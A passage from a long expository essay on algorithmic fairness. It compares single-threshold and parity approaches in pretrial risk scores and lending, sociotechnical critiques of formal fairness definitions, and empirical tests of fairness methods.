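With one threshold, the court detains everyone whose risk is 30% or 40%, whatever their group. The false positive rates differ because half of group E has a risk that high, compared with 14% of group F. To equalize the rates, the court must release people in group E with a 30% risk and detain people in group F with a 20% risk. Group E then suffers 75 more crimes, and group F has 100 more people in jail to prevent 20 crimes. If violence mostly harms people in the offender's own community, as Corbett-Davies and Goel think, both groups end up worse off.

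Economists call the underlying problem infra-marginality. Whether a threshold is right depends on the people at the margin, whose risk is close to it. An error rate averages over many people far from the margin, so it depends heavily on how risk is distributed within the group.

The same thing happens with real data. In Broward County, the police later arrested 21% of Black defendants and 12% of white defendants for a violent offence. Starting from a threshold of 25%, Corbett-Davies and Goel calculated that the best way to equalize false positive rates would be to use 31% for Black defendants and 17% for white ones. (Their 2018 text attaches the two figures to the wrong groups, as its own conclusion about who faces the stricter rule makes clear.)

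A group's false positive rate can even fall when its situation gets worse. If prosecutors began charging people in group E with minor drug offences, and the court released 250 new defendants with a 10% risk, the group's rate would drop from 43% to 33%, although the court would be detaining the same people as before.

Hardt and colleagues had hoped that requiring equal error rates would push institutions to collect better data on groups they predict badly. Corbett-Davies and Goel found that the requirement could instead encourage institutions to use worse data. Their model predicted violence about equally well for Black and white defendants, but the false positive rates for the two groups were far apart. They could equalize these rates by discarding information about Black defendants until the scores were barely better than chance. This works only when false positive rates are the sole target,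 because it also makes the court miss more of the Black defendants who would go on to offend.

Corbett-Davies and Goel also defend scores that use protected traits. Women in Broward County with a COMPAS score of 7 reoffended about as often as men with a score of 5. A court that used one cutoff for both would therefore detain some women who were less likely to reoffend than some of the men it released. Wisconsin avoids this by using separate risk assessments for men and women.

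Corbett-Davies and Goel treat the single threshold as a starting point. Different thresholds may be right if detaining a single parent does more harm than detaining someone without children, or if lending more to one group would improve the distribution of wealth in the long run. A single threshold also depends on accurate estimates of risk. American police are more likely to arrest Black and Hispanic people for drug crimes than white people who commit the same crimes, so a score that predicts all arrests can overstate the risk that minorities pose. They call this label bias and consider it perhaps the most serious obstacle to fair machine learning. They prefer to predict arrests for violence, which match victims' reports more closely.

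An expanded version of the paper, *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues, 2023), considers decisions where people disagree about how to balance competing goals, such as a college's goals of admitting well-prepared students and a diverse class. It proves that, for a broad family of such preferences, common fairness criteria almost always lead to a policy that everyone with those preferences would reject in favour of another feasible policy. In the college example, the college could instead admit a class that is both more diverse and better prepared. One prominent definition of fairness would force the college to admit every applicant with the same probability. The proof does not apply to people who value a fairness criterion for its own sake, because their preferences fall outside the family.

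### What a loan does to the borrower

A decision can also change the people it concerns. Repaying a loan raises a person's credit score, and defaulting lowers it. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018) asked in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* whether parity rules still help a disadvantaged group given this effect.

In their model, a share π(*x*) of the group has score *x*. The bank lends to people with that score with probability τ(*x*), and they repay with probability ρ(*x*). In the version that the researchers simulated, a repaid loan adds 75 points to the score and a default takes away 150. The expected change for a borrower is therefore

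Δ(*x*) = 75ρ(*x*) − 150(1 − ρ(*x*)),

and the group's average score changes by

Δμ = Σₓ π(*x*) τ(*x*) Δ(*x*).

A loan raises the borrower's expected credit score if the chance of repayment is above two thirds. A bank that loses four times as much on a default as it earns from a repaid loan will lend only if that chance is above 80%, so it refuses some people whom a loan would probably help. Liu and colleagues prove that if the bank's break-even point is higher than the borrowers', a bank that simply maximizes profit never lowers a group's average score.

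The following table applies the model to an invented group of 100 people. The bank starts with the safest applicants and works down.

| Chance of repaying | People | Expected change per loan | Share of group with a loan so far | Change in group's average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | +52.5 | 10% | +5.25 |
| 70% | 20 | +7.5 | 30% | +6.75 |
| 60% | 20 | −15 | 50% | +3.75 |
| 50% | 10 | −37.5 | 60% | 0 |
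| 40% | 40 | −60 | 100% | −24 |

Without a fairness rule, the bank lends to ten people and the group's average score rises by 5.25 points. Under demographic parity, if this group is a small minority, the bank will lend to both groups at close to the most profitable rate for the majority. Lending to 30% of each group helps the minority more than profit maximization does, and lending to 60% leaves its average score unchanged. At 70%, ten people with only a 40% chance of repaying receive loans, and the average falls by 6 points.

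Equal opportunity can cause the same kind of harm. It can also lead the bank to lend less to the disadvantaged group than it would with no rule. This can happen when the group is very unequal and most of its members who would repay are already above the bank's threshold, so that the group's true positive rate is higher than the majority's. Liu and colleagues found cases where equal opportunity helps and demographic parity harms, and cases where the reverse is true.

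They then ran the model on the American credit scores that Hardt and colleagues had used, comparing Black and white borrowers. When a default cost the bank four times what a repaid loan earned, demographic parity led to so much lending that the average score of Black borrowers fell. Equal opportunity had a similar effect to profit maximization, and neither lowered the average. When a default cost ten times what a repaid loan earned, the bank lent so cautiously that none of the three rules lowered it. Only the scores and repayment rates came from data. The researchers assumed that repaying a loan raised a borrower's score by 75 points, defaulting lowered it by 150, and being refused left it unchanged. The simulation covered one round of lending.

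Parity does better if the bank underestimates how often the disadvantaged group repays. If the people rated at 60% in the table actually repay 70% of the time, lending to half of the group raises its average by 8.25 points instead of 3.75. Parity can also do better over a longer period. In Hu and Chen's theoretical model of the labour market, a temporary parity rule in hiring leads to a lasting, more equal equilibrium because more members of the underrepresented group invest in training.

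Liu and colleagues conclude that anyone who can model such effects accurately can target them directly instead of using a parity rule. The bank could maximize the disadvantaged group's average score, subject to a limit on lost profit. If the limit allowed it, the bank in the example would lend only to the 30 safest applicants. *Performative Prediction* (2023) treats delayed impact as one of many cases in which a prediction changes what it predicts. This possibility is a reason to evaluate a model after people have begun to use it.

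### Profit and welfare

Kasy (2024), an economist at Oxford, argues more broadly in *Algorithmic bias and racial inequality* that most definitions of fairness express the interests of the decision maker. In his example, a company uses an algorithm to promote the employees who will add most to profits. The algorithm predicts that one Black employee is likely to have children and that another will have to care for elderly relatives, so the company promotes neither. An economist called as a witness could testify that the algorithm is unbiased because it maximizes profit as intended.

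Most fairness definitions allow unequal treatment if differences in merit justify it, and merit here means contribution to profit. Kasy proves that as an employer's profit approaches its maximum, the differences between groups in error rates and predictive parity shrink to zero. He concludes that these definitions measure departures from profit maximization.

The proof is narrower than this conclusion because its maximum is the profit of an employer who knows in advance how productive every candidate will be. Real employers have to guess, and they can make the best possible use of limited information and still fall far short of that maximum. The court in the earlier example did the best it could with its risk estimates, and its false positive rates were 43% and 11%. Kasy does list poor measurement and limited data among the reasons real decisions violate fairness criteria. He also makes an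 exception for demographic parity, which does not refer to merit.

Kasy would rather study how decisions affect the distribution of welfare, both between groups and within them. Let *Y*₁ be a person's welfare if hired and *Y*₀ their welfare if not, and let *d*(*x*) be the probability of hiring someone with features *x*. Social welfare is then

*W* = Σₓ P(*x*) × { *d*(*x*) E[*v*(*Y*₁) | *x*] + (1 − *d*(*x*)) E[*v*(*Y*₀) | *x*] },

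where E stands for an average and *v* gives more weight to gains for people who are badly off. For instance, *v* could be the square root of income in thousands of dollars. A job that raises one person's income from $16,000 to $36,000 would then add 2 to the total, and a job that raises another's from $100,000 to $121,000 would add 1.

Even demographic parity can fall short when judged by its consequences. If one group starts out poorer, hiring the same share of both groups leaves it poorer, and closing the gap would require hiring a larger share of its members. Better prediction can also satisfy more of the usual fairness criteria while making treatment more unequal.

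### Prediction, intervention and access

This formula requires two forecasts for each person, one for each possible decision, but most prediction systems provide only one. Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2018) point out in *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* that a pretrial score estimates what a defendant would do if released, while the outcome of detention is assumed.

Mitchell and colleagues also object that researchers consider too few options. A court choosing between release and jail could instead send text reminders of court dates, or pay for transport and childcare. A bank could offer a longer loan at lower interest. Fairness criteria can test how a decision maker distributes the available options, but not whether any of those options is acceptable.

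When a decision can include offering help, the people at highest risk may not be the ones who should get it. A defendant with a 60% chance of missing court because of an addiction may ignore a reminder, while one with a 30% chance who often confuses dates may need only a reminder. Similarly, the subsidy that Abebe and colleagues described could do the most for a family at moderate risk of ruin. Choosing well requires an estimate of how much the help would change each person's outcome, which a risk score does not provide.

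Money spent on better predictions might also do more good if it paid for more help. For example, a job-counselling programme might have 200 places and use a score to select applicants. If 40% of those selected would otherwise stay unemployed for a year, the programme reaches 80 people who need it. Better data might raise the share to 50% and the number reached to 100. Adding 100 places instead would admit applicants with slightly lower scores. If 30% of them need the programme, the number reached would rise to 110. About 67 extra places would reach the same 20 additional people as the better data, so the data is the better purchase only if it costs less than those places.

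Corbett-Davies and Goel observe that a short list of features often provides most of a score's predictive power, so further accuracy can be expensive. If a programme has room for everyone, prediction is useful only for sparing people a service they do not need. Corbett-Davies and colleagues give the example of diabetes screening, which could in principle cover every adult, but healthy people may have to take time off work for it.

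### Who weighs the effects

All of these methods require someone to put a value on outcomes. Card and Smith (2020), in *On Consequentialism and Fairness*, think that judging decisions by their results is a useful basis for criticizing fairness research, but conclude that valuing those results is "inherently contested and political". The values chosen can affect outcomes more than any parity rule. The court that valued preventing a crime at four detentions detained 416 people in groups E and F who would not have offended. Equalizing the false positive rates would lower that number by 95. If the court valued a prevented crime at eight detentions, the threshold would fall to 12.5% and the number would rise to 696. At two detentions, the threshold would be 50%, and the court would detain nobody.

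People also have to decide whose welfare counts and how to measure it. One option is to measure resources, such as credit scores, which are only a means to a better life. According to *Measuring justice in machine learning* (2020), such measures are easy to compare and check in public, but critics say they miss relevant differences in people's circumstances. Mitchell and colleagues note, for example, that refusing someone a loan for education may do very different harm from refusing a similar loan for a holiday home.

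The effects of decisions are also hard to estimate. Kasy's method compares people with the same recorded features who received different decisions. A strict threshold produces no such pairs, because it gives everyone with the same features the same decision. An institution that follows the single-threshold rule would therefore have to randomize some cases, or rely on older decisions by people who judged similar cases differently. Even that evidence could miss effects on others. A new risk score may change whom police officers arrest or what prosecutors charge, and Corbett-Davies and Goel admit that such reactions are hard to quantify.

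Some wrongs may not be losses of welfare. Card and Smith describe moral theories that forbid certain acts whatever their results. Mathematically, these theories remove options before anyone compares outcomes. Someone might hold that a state must never jail people for crimes they have not committed, or that it owes members of every group the same protection against wrongful detention. Such a person could accept every calculation about groups E and F and still believe that acting rightly requires accepting the lost welfare. That position is hardest to defend when the people who lose welfare are the ones the rule should protect, like the borrowers whose scores fell under demographic parity.

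For other social goals, this view suggests estimating how a policy affects people, and adopting a simple condition as a target only if meeting it would leave them better off.

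## The view that formal definitions leave out the social system

In most American courts that use risk scores, the score is a recommendation that the judge may ignore, but the case for a single threshold assumes that the court detains everyone whose risk is above the threshold. Critics of formalization think that such differences between a model and the institution around it often matter more than anything inside the model. They object that the mathematics describes a tool, while people are treated fairly or unfairly by the court, bank or employer that uses it. They rarely dispute the theorems or the welfare calculations.

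### Five abstraction traps

The best-known statement of this view is *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (Selbst, boyd and colleagues, 2019). Its co-authors include Sorelle Friedler and Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who had helped develop the model of construct and observed spaces. The paper calls most individual contributions to the field excellent on their own terms, but it criticizes a habit that students learn on their first day of computer science, which is to describe a program by its inputs and outputs and ignore where the inputs come from.

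This habit, called abstraction, lets one method serve many purposes. But the fairness of a trial or a hiring process depends on much that happens outside the program. Selbst and colleagues describe five ways of leaving too much out, which they call traps. All five can affect a score that estimates whether a defendant will miss court or commit a crime before trial.

Designers fall into the framing trap when they model only part of the system that they want to be fair. Imagine a state where judges release half of all defendants, whatever their race. The state introduces a score that recommends releasing 70% of each race in every county, so it satisfies demographic parity. In a rural county, where 800 of 1,000 defendants are white, the judges follow the recommendations. In a city, where 800 of 1,000 are Black, the judges ignore them. The state now releases 660 of its 1,000 white defendants and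 540 of its 1,000 Black defendants. Each judge treats both races alike, and so does the score, but the state has a gap of 12 percentage points that it did not have before. (Something similar happened in Kentucky, according to research by Megan Stevenson.)

To avoid this trap, Selbst and colleagues recommend what the sociologist John Law calls heterogeneous engineering, which means designing for people and machines together. A mobile phone is useless without a network operator, technical standards and a regulator, so a company that ignored them would fail. Similarly, designers of a risk score should find out how judges in a particular court respond to scores and include those responses in the model. They should also state whether a fairness guarantee covers the score or the judge's decision.

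The portability trap is reusing a method where its assumptions no longer hold. Programmers value code that works anywhere, and the same algorithm can predict loan defaults, poor job performance or missed court dates. Some researchers have built fairness modules that attach to any such algorithm. But which mistakes matter most depends on the setting. When an employer screens résumés, a false positive leads to an extra interview, while a false negative ends someone's chance of the job. When a court uses a risk score, a false positive can keep a harmless person in jail. Even a score moved from one court to another can mislead, for instance if missing a hearing mainly reflects poverty in one of them.

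The suggested remedy comes from the anthropologist Madeleine Akrich, who studied French lighting equipment that failed in West Africa. The engineers had not considered how villagers would share a generator or pay for the electricity. Akrich called the expectations about users that are built into a technology its "script". Selbst and colleagues want developers to write down their software's script, including where the software should not be used. They also want buyers to assume that a ready-made "fair" algorithm may need changing.

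People fall into the formalism trap when they treat a mathematical definition as the whole meaning of fairness. Much of discrimination law concerns procedure. An employer who fires someone because of race breaks the law, but firing the same person for another reason may be legal, although the outcome is the same. Even failing to meet the four-fifths ratio only begins an argument. The employer can answer that a selection test is related to the job, and the worker can reply that an equally effective and less discriminatory test was available. A program that enforces the ratio leaves this argument out. People also change their minds about which distinctions are wrong, usually through politics, and a definition written into code does not change with them.

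A risk score with equal error rates can still be unfair to a defendant whose file contains a mistake. Selbst and colleagues suggest using a model that people can understand and giving defence lawyers a formal way to challenge its result before the judge. They also want designers to consult the people whom the score will affect. Otherwise developers may agree among themselves that a formula has solved the problem, when it only looks solved because they defined it so narrowly.

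A new tool can also change the system it enters, which is the ripple effect trap. Judges may defer to a score because it looks rigorous, or resist it because they resent a private company's influence. At sentencing, a score that measures danger may draw attention away from other purposes of punishment, such as rehabilitation. The COMPAS questionnaire asked how many of a person's friends had been arrested, and a defendant who guesses why has a reason to lie. If a county adopts a score to release more people, a newly elected government could use it to jail more. Selbst and colleagues recommend running pilot studies to see how judges and others react, and planning for such changes.

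The last trap, solutionism, is to overlook the possibility that the best answer involves no new technology. A designer who starts with an algorithm and then considers more and more of its social setting never gets to ask whether to build it. A county that wants to jail fewer people before trial could release everyone charged with a nonviolent crime by default and would need no risk score for those cases. Selbst and colleagues therefore suggest considering the traps in reverse order. They accept that a score may be the best option, or that a law may require one.

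The paper illustrates the traps with examples but does not measure how common or harmful each one is. Its remedies also require long work with judges, lawyers and defendants, and the researchers interviewed by Fahimi and colleagues seldom had time for that.

### Measuring the distance to an ideal

Even a model that included the judge and the jail might not settle what anyone ought to do. In *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective*, Fazelpour and Lipton (2020) explain why, using political philosophy's distinction between ideal and non-ideal theory. Ideal theorists describe a perfectly just world and judge the actual world by how far it falls short. Non-ideal theorists start from an injustice that people complain about, look for its causes, and ask who should do what about them.

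Fazelpour and Lipton regard most fairness research as ideal theory on a small scale. Researchers imagine a fair state of affairs, such as one in which race makes no difference to lending. They choose a statistic that measures how far the actual world is from it, then adjust an algorithm to reduce that distance.

Measuring fairness with statistics can miss injustices, because nearly all the statistics compare groups. A judge who denies parole to everyone, whatever the case, treats all groups equally but still violates the prisoners' right to due process. Statistics can also make different problems look alike. At American universities, Asian students are overrepresented compared with white students, and white students compared with Black students. Demographic parity counts both gaps as violations. But the first gap arose despite discrimination against Asian Americans, and the second because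 of discrimination against Black Americans, so they may call for different responses.

Reducing the distance can even do harm. Fazelpour and Lipton describe research by Lipton, Chouldechova and Julian McAuley on methods that equalize outcomes for men and women without using an applicant's sex. Using real admissions data from a graduate programme in computer science, the researchers found that such a method relied on clues to an applicant's sex, such as their subfield. Suppose, for example, that a programme knows only each applicant's subfield and must admit men and women at the same rate. It can do so only by admitting the same share of applicants from each subfield.

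| | Applicants | Admitted before | Admitted with parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women in human-computer interaction | 60 | 6 | 9 |
| Men in human-computer interaction | 40 | 4 | 6 |
| Women in machine learning | 20 | 4 | 3 |
| Men in machine learning | 80 | 16 | 12 |
| **All women** | 80 | 10 (12.5%) | 12 (15%) |
| **All men** | 120 | 20 (16.7%) | 18 (15%) |

The programme achieves parity, but it now admits fewer women in machine learning, the subfield with the fewest women. Future applicants would also learn that women do better by staying in the subfield where they are already common.

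Another difficulty is assigning responsibility. If poor schools leave members of one group less prepared for work, an employer's hiring figures will show a gap, but not how much of it the employer caused or ought to repair.

Fazelpour and Lipton apply the same reasoning to the impossibility theorems. A bank controls its own decisions, but its applicants' incomes and past defaults result from a long history of other people's actions. The theorems show that the bank cannot remove every disparity at once by changing its decisions, not that fairness is impossible. They still create a problem for ideal theory, because when closing one gap widens another, the ideal alone cannot determine which gap to close.

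Fazelpour and Lipton prefer to treat an ideal as a hypothesis about what would answer a complaint, which people revise if acting on it does not help. Metrics remain useful as signs that something needs investigation. This approach resembles the view that decisions should be judged by their consequences, and they cite the work of Liu and colleagues on lending in support. Unlike that view, their approach also considers how a disparity arose and who is responsible. However, they describe it only in general terms and do not work through a case. People who disagree about fairness often disagree about causes as well, so tracing an injustice to its origin may not end the dispute.

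### Looking beyond a single decision

*Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness* (Green, 2021) also treats the theorems as a product of an unequal society, and suggests what a court or government could do about it. Green starts from two ideas of equality in law and philosophy. Formal equality means treating like cases alike at the moment of decision. Substantive equality is about hierarchies that rank some groups below others, and whether institutions reinforce them. Green thinks fairness researchers have mostly worked on formal equality, because they study the inputs and outputs of one decision in isolation.

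His main example is a risk score that never makes a mistake. In the earlier example of groups C and D, 500 of 1,000 people in group C would reoffend and 200 of 1,000 in group D. A perfect score flags exactly those people, so it meets all the conditions that an ordinary score cannot meet at once. Yet a court that follows the score jails two and a half times as many people from group C as from group D. If discrimination in schooling and housing led to group C's higher crime rate, the court is penalizing the group for the effects of that discrimination while appearing perfectly fair. Green believes this describes pretrial detention in the United States. He accepts that reoffending rates differ by race even after allowing for biased policing, and attributes the difference to past and present discrimination.

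According to Green, the theorems create a painful dilemma only when one group has more of the trait that counts against people and the institution punishes people for having it. Reformers can try to reduce the difference between groups before the decision, which Green calls the relational response, or reduce the harm that follows from the decision, which Green calls the structural response.

Chouldechova's equation can show how much improving social conditions or shortening detention would help. Suppose a flag from the court's original, imperfect score means 60 days in jail. Among people who would not reoffend, those in group C then spend an average of 12 days in jail, and those in group D spend 3. If better schools and housing lower group C's base rate from 50% to 35%, its false positive rate falls from 20% to 11%, and the difference between the groups falls from nine days to about three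 and a half. If the court also cuts detention to ten days, the difference falls to a little over half a day.

Green gives some evidence that such reforms can work. Several jurisdictions stopped seeking detention for people accused of misdemeanours and nonviolent felonies, and saw no increase in reoffending. Programmes that offered defendants support instead of jail improved their lives and reduced reoffending. He also cites research finding that detention prevents crime while it lasts but makes later crime more likely, with no net effect on crime.

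In Green's procedure, substantive algorithmic fairness, reformers choose the reform before they ask whether an algorithm could help. For example, a score might identify people who need support, and some states already use software to help clear old criminal records. If neither condition applies, Green accepts the ordinary fairness tests.

Green's proposal would change the situation to which the theorems apply, so it is generous to call this "escaping" them, and they still hold for whatever difference between groups remains. Better schools also take years to affect crime, and judges have to make decisions about defendants in the meantime. Some people who think the theorems force an open choice would agree with Green that changing the base rates is the better course. His more distinctive claim is that adjusting risk scores makes pretrial detention look legitimate and so delays deeper reform.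 Narayanan, who shares many of Green's concerns, points out that claims of this kind are hard to test.

### Fairness as a category error

Selbst and colleagues remarked that calling a technology fair or just apart from its social setting is a category error, meaning that it applies a concept to the wrong kind of thing. This idea is central to Narayanan's criticism. Someone who asks whether an algorithm is fair may be asking about the statistics of its outputs, which he thinks are only loosely connected to justice. Or they may be asking about an institution's whole decision-making process, which nobody can judge by studying the algorithm alone.

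As part of his argument, Narayanan imagines a version of COMPAS with no racial disparity. One could still object that jailing people for crimes they might commit fails to respect them as responsible agents, who can choose not to offend. Comparing defendants with one another cannot answer this objection, because it concerns what the state owes every defendant. One could also object to the effects on neighbourhoods that already have many people in jail. Narayanan argues only that these objections deserve a debate, not that they succeed.

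Narayanan's second example is hiring software. If an employer chooses one applicant in ten by lottery to interview, the process satisfies demographic parity. It also satisfies equalized odds, because it selects 10% of the good applicants and 10% of the bad ones in every group, but it is useless for finding good workers. Narayanan suspects that some hiring products are not much better. Vendors advertise that their software has passed bias audits, but as far as he knows, none has let outsiders check whether its scores predict job performance. Some products have applicants play a game in which they decide when to pop a virtual balloon. When journalists tested Retorio, which scores video interviews, they found that digitally adding a bookshelf to the background or glasses to the candidate made the same video score much higher.

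Employers mostly use such software to fill low-paid jobs in shops and call centres, and rarely to hire the engineers who build it. The indignity of performing for a machine therefore falls mainly on poorer people, and testing one product at a time cannot detect this. Narayanan thinks the software hides the fact that employers do not know how to choose good workers, so he calls checking it for bias "a bandage for a bandage". His evidence is only suggestive, because the absence of outside tests does not prove that the products fail, and the bookshelf result concerns only one product.

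The lack of a right to appeal is a different kind of problem. A person whom a program wrongly accuses of welfare fraud needs to see the evidence and have someone correct it. Making false accusations equally common in every group would not help that person. Narayanan observes that agencies and companies have been more willing to fix statistical disparities than to provide appeals. Appeals require staff, and saving on staff is a major reason to automate. He says vendors repeatedly promise full automation and then, after mistakes, point to small print that requires a human to make the final decision.

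His deepest objection concerns how people learn what they value. An algorithm needs a goal before it can search for the best policy. In 1959 the political scientist Charles Lindblom argued in *The Science of "Muddling Through"* that public administrators do not, and could not, settle their goals first. They have no general ranking of freedom against security, because how much of one they would give up for the other depends on the case. They find out what they value by comparing particular policies, and they can agree on a policy without agreeing on its purpose.

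If Lindblom is right, officials who are asked for an explicit goal at the start do not have one. The most persistent party may then supply one, or the programmers may choose whatever is easiest to compute. Narayanan thinks something like this happened when health systems began using algorithms to allocate organs for transplant. The algorithms favoured total benefit over other moral considerations, such as whether some patients deserved an organ more, and this large change in medical ethics took place with little public debate.

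This directly challenges the claim that formal definitions usefully force people to state their goals. But it also suggests a better use for the mathematics, which is to give officials the concrete policies that Lindblom thought they needed. A legislator may not know how many detentions she would accept to prevent one violent crime. She could still compare the results for groups E and F, where raising that number from four to eight led the court to jail many more people who would not have offended.

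### Designing algorithmic bureaucracies

Narayanan wants researchers to keep using measurement and to study what he calls algorithmic bureaucracies, public or private organizations that make decisions about people partly with software. He compares them with traditional bureaucracies at three levels.

| Level | Traditional bureaucracy | Algorithmic bureaucracy |
|---|---|---|
| Values and goals | Officials work them out while making policy and do not state them separately | Someone must state them explicitly |
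| Policies | Rules that sort people into categories | Machine learning models, written rules, or both |
| Individual cases | Front-line staff | Staff and software together |

At the level of values, the task is to find a process for setting goals that the public can inspect and that reflects a compromise among the people concerned. Because of Lindblom's argument, Narayanan expects that this will have to happen while engineers build and test models, so that people can see what each goal would mean in practice. He also suggests combining models with simple categories, since a purely predictive system may make this process difficult.

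Narayanan thinks researchers have measured too little at the level of policies. They have carefully optimized accuracy but left questions such as the right threshold for detention to intuition. Megan Stevenson and Sandra Mayson studied that question by asking people whether they would rather be the victim of a given crime or spend a given amount of time in jail. The answers implied that even a short time in jail does grave harm. Stevenson and Mayson concluded that no existing risk score can identify people dangerous enough to justify detention. Other methods might give different answers, but this is evidence about the value that Corbett-Davies and Goel's threshold requires. It also bears on whether courts should detain people based on risk scores at all, a question that comparing error rates doesn't address.

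In individual cases, front-line staff do more than apply rules. Judges often depart from a risk score for moral reasons that its designers left out, such as the lower culpability of young defendants. In *Street-Level Algorithms*, Ali Alkhatib and Michael Bernstein point out that a human official who meets an unusual case can rethink what the policy means, while a trained model applies the boundary it already has, sometimes with high confidence. But human discretion does not guarantee good judgment. In one study that Narayanan cites, only 10% of judges did better than the algorithm when they overrode it, apparently because those judges used information that the algorithm lacked. Designers would need to find out what those judges know and help the others use it.

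Under this approach, a fairness study of a pretrial score would examine how judges read the score, whether its explanations help them notice when it is wrong, what an appeal costs, and how often appeals succeed. Statistics about the score's errors would be a small part of the evidence.

### What the critics leave out

Every model omits something, as Selbst and colleagues acknowledge. Including everyone and everything connected with a risk score would destroy the benefits of abstraction. They advise including at least one technical and one social element, which still leaves many choices. A model might include judges but not the police, or the police but not the schools. To discredit a model for an omission, a critic therefore has to show that including the missing part would change the conclusion, as it does for the state with two counties.

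Models that include more of the social system are also harder to test. ProPublica could check COMPAS's error rates against public records, and Barenstein could later find the mistake in ProPublica's data. Green's procedure begins by asking whether a disparity reflects a social hierarchy. Two careful people could disagree about that, and data would not settle the question as neatly. Each element added to a model also needs its own assumptions. Selbst and colleagues warn that when too little is known about a setting, approximations are as likely to make things worse as better, and they would often prefer not to build the tool. But without the tool, a judge decides alone, with biases that may be harder to measure. A defender of formal methods could instead make narrow claims and state their limits clearly.

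Such claims have exposed real wrongs. Green cites ProPublica's investigation as an example of how statistics can support structural reform. Narayanan credits the fairness movement with pressing companies and governments to correct some discriminatory systems, including a résumé screener that Amazon abandoned, although he finds few such cases.

The critics have often had less to offer engineers. *A Sociotechnical View of Algorithmic Fairness* (Dolata, Feuerriegel and Schwabe, 2021) reviews 310 articles and finds questionable assumptions on both sides. Technical researchers often assume that they can translate legal and moral ideas into mathematics without losing anything. Social critics tend to treat all technical methods as one "black box", although the methods differ in socially important ways, such as whether they require data about people's race or an explicit account of a society's prejudices.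 Dolata and colleagues also find that some legal scholars idealize human judgment. Narayanan similarly complains that structural critics' limited engagement with technical detail has left them with important but blunt questions, such as which systems anyone should build. He hopes for a "third wave" of research that combines technical detail with institutional reform.

In *Fairness Research For Machine Learning Should Integrate Societal Considerations*, Bian and You (2025) argue for both better fairness measures and more attention to society. They report meeting colleagues and reviewers who thought social considerations were not a computer scientist's job. Their experiments, however, concern the measures. Most existing measures handle a single trait with two values, and Bian and You want ones that can directly handle several traits with many values each.

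*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026), a doctoral thesis, goes further. It first addresses why audits of small groups are unreliable. Suppose an employer selects half of all applicants by lottery. In a group of ten, there is a 17% chance that three or fewer are selected, which would fail the four-fifths test even though the employer did nothing wrong. In a group of a thousand, a selection rate of 30% or less is practically impossible. Ferrara replaces the fixed four-fifths limit with a statistical test that accounts for the group's size and identifies groups too small to support a conclusion.

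The thesis then covers networks and rankings, where what happens to one person depends on others. A navigation service that improves traffic across a city may take customers away from the shops in one neighbourhood, even if each driver gets a good route. A test that looks at drivers one at a time would miss the shops' loss. "Structural" has a narrower meaning here than in Green's work, since it refers to connections among people or places and not to social hierarchy. The thesis shows that researchers can add such connections to a model and still test it, but a judge's habits or a defendant's right of appeal would be much harder to represent this way.

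Anyone who applies this view to another social goal would describe the institutions involved, including who makes decisions and who can challenge those decisions, before choosing what to measure.

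## Did fairness methods change what happened to people?

People who hold these four views would expect different results when an institution adopts a fairness method. Those who treat fairness as a mathematical condition expect a system that meets it to treat people better. Critics who study the whole institution expect judges, officials or companies to undo much of the improvement before it reaches anyone. Narayanan, one of those critics, judges that the fairness movement has been "only minimally effective" at preventing harm from automated decisions. He credits it with a few repairs, including a change to Meta's advertising system and a change British police made to a risk tool after complaints that it flagged too many people from poor neighbourhoods.

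His claim is about harm to people, which is harder to measure than a model's statistics. If judges ignore a score, improving its fairness metric may not change any decisions. Even when decisions do change, people may not be better off, as in the simulation where parity in lending lowered borrowers' credit scores. We can therefore ask of each study whether the metric improved, whether decisions changed, and whether people were better off.

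### Tests on stored data

Most of the evidence concerns metrics. In 2016, Hardt and colleagues proposed equalizing error rates by setting a separate threshold for each group, and other researchers then wrote hundreds of papers that claimed to improve on the method. *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (Cruz and Hardt, 2023) tested whether the newer methods were better.

Earlier comparisons of threshold adjustment with newer fairness methods had two errors. Researchers usually adjusted thresholds until error rates were exactly equal across groups, but let the newer methods leave a small gap, which makes it easier to stay accurate. For example, if a newer method is 80% accurate with a gap of five percentage points between groups, and threshold adjustment is 78% accurate with no gap, those figures don't show which is better. The methods also started from different underlying models,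 so a newer method could score higher just because its model predicted better.

To find out how accurate each model would be without any fairness constraint, Cruz and Hardt chose new thresholds for its scores based on accuracy alone. They called this unprocessing. They then took the most accurate unprocessed model and adjusted its thresholds to leave a gap of any chosen size, such as five points, so that they could compare it with the other models at the same gap.

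Their main data were five sets of American census records, with 0.6 to 2.3 million rows each, which they used to predict outcomes such as income and health insurance. They trained 1,000 models on each set and 11,000 in all. At every size of gap they allowed, adjusting the thresholds of the single most accurate model matched or beat every other method. Adjusting thresholds was also quick, while one of the best rival methods took about ten times as long to train as an ordinary model.

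Hardt helped invent the method that performed best, but the data are public and others can repeat the test. More importantly, Cruz and Hardt could try only five rival methods, because few others had usable code. They also used only tabular data, not images or text, and took no position on whether anyone should equalize error rates.

A later, broader comparison, *Bias Begins with Data* (Simson, Fabris and colleagues, 2025), applied seven fairness methods to 44 datasets, which gave 136 combinations of data and protected traits. In many cases the method changed accuracy or fairness by no more than 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. Where fairness improved noticeably, accuracy often fell. The ranking of the methods varied by dataset, and none was consistently best. These results do not refute Cruz and Hardt, because Simson and colleagues did not adjust the methods to leave the same fairness gap before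 ranking them. But they suggest that an agency using an off-the-shelf fairness method may get very little from it.

An agency may care less about which fairness method works best than about how much accuracy it would lose by using one. Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020), in *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, measured this loss in four settings where help is scarce. A Kansas county could offer mental health outreach to 500 people at risk of returning to jail. San Jose, California, had too few inspectors to check its 4,500 apartment buildings and similar properties every year. El Salvador's education ministry wanted to find the 10,000 students in one region who were most likely to drop out. The fourth setting was a hypothetical programme to help 1,000 teachers' appeals for classroom supplies on the website DonorsChoose.

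Rodolfa and colleagues measured the share of those in need whom each programme would reach (the true positive rate). In the Kansas model, this share was about 50% higher for white people than for everyone else. In El Salvador, the disparity concerned students who were old for their grade and reached 250%. The researchers then set separate thresholds using data from one period and tested them on a later one. The disparities shrank substantially in all four settings, and the share of selected cases that needed help changed by less than one percentage point.

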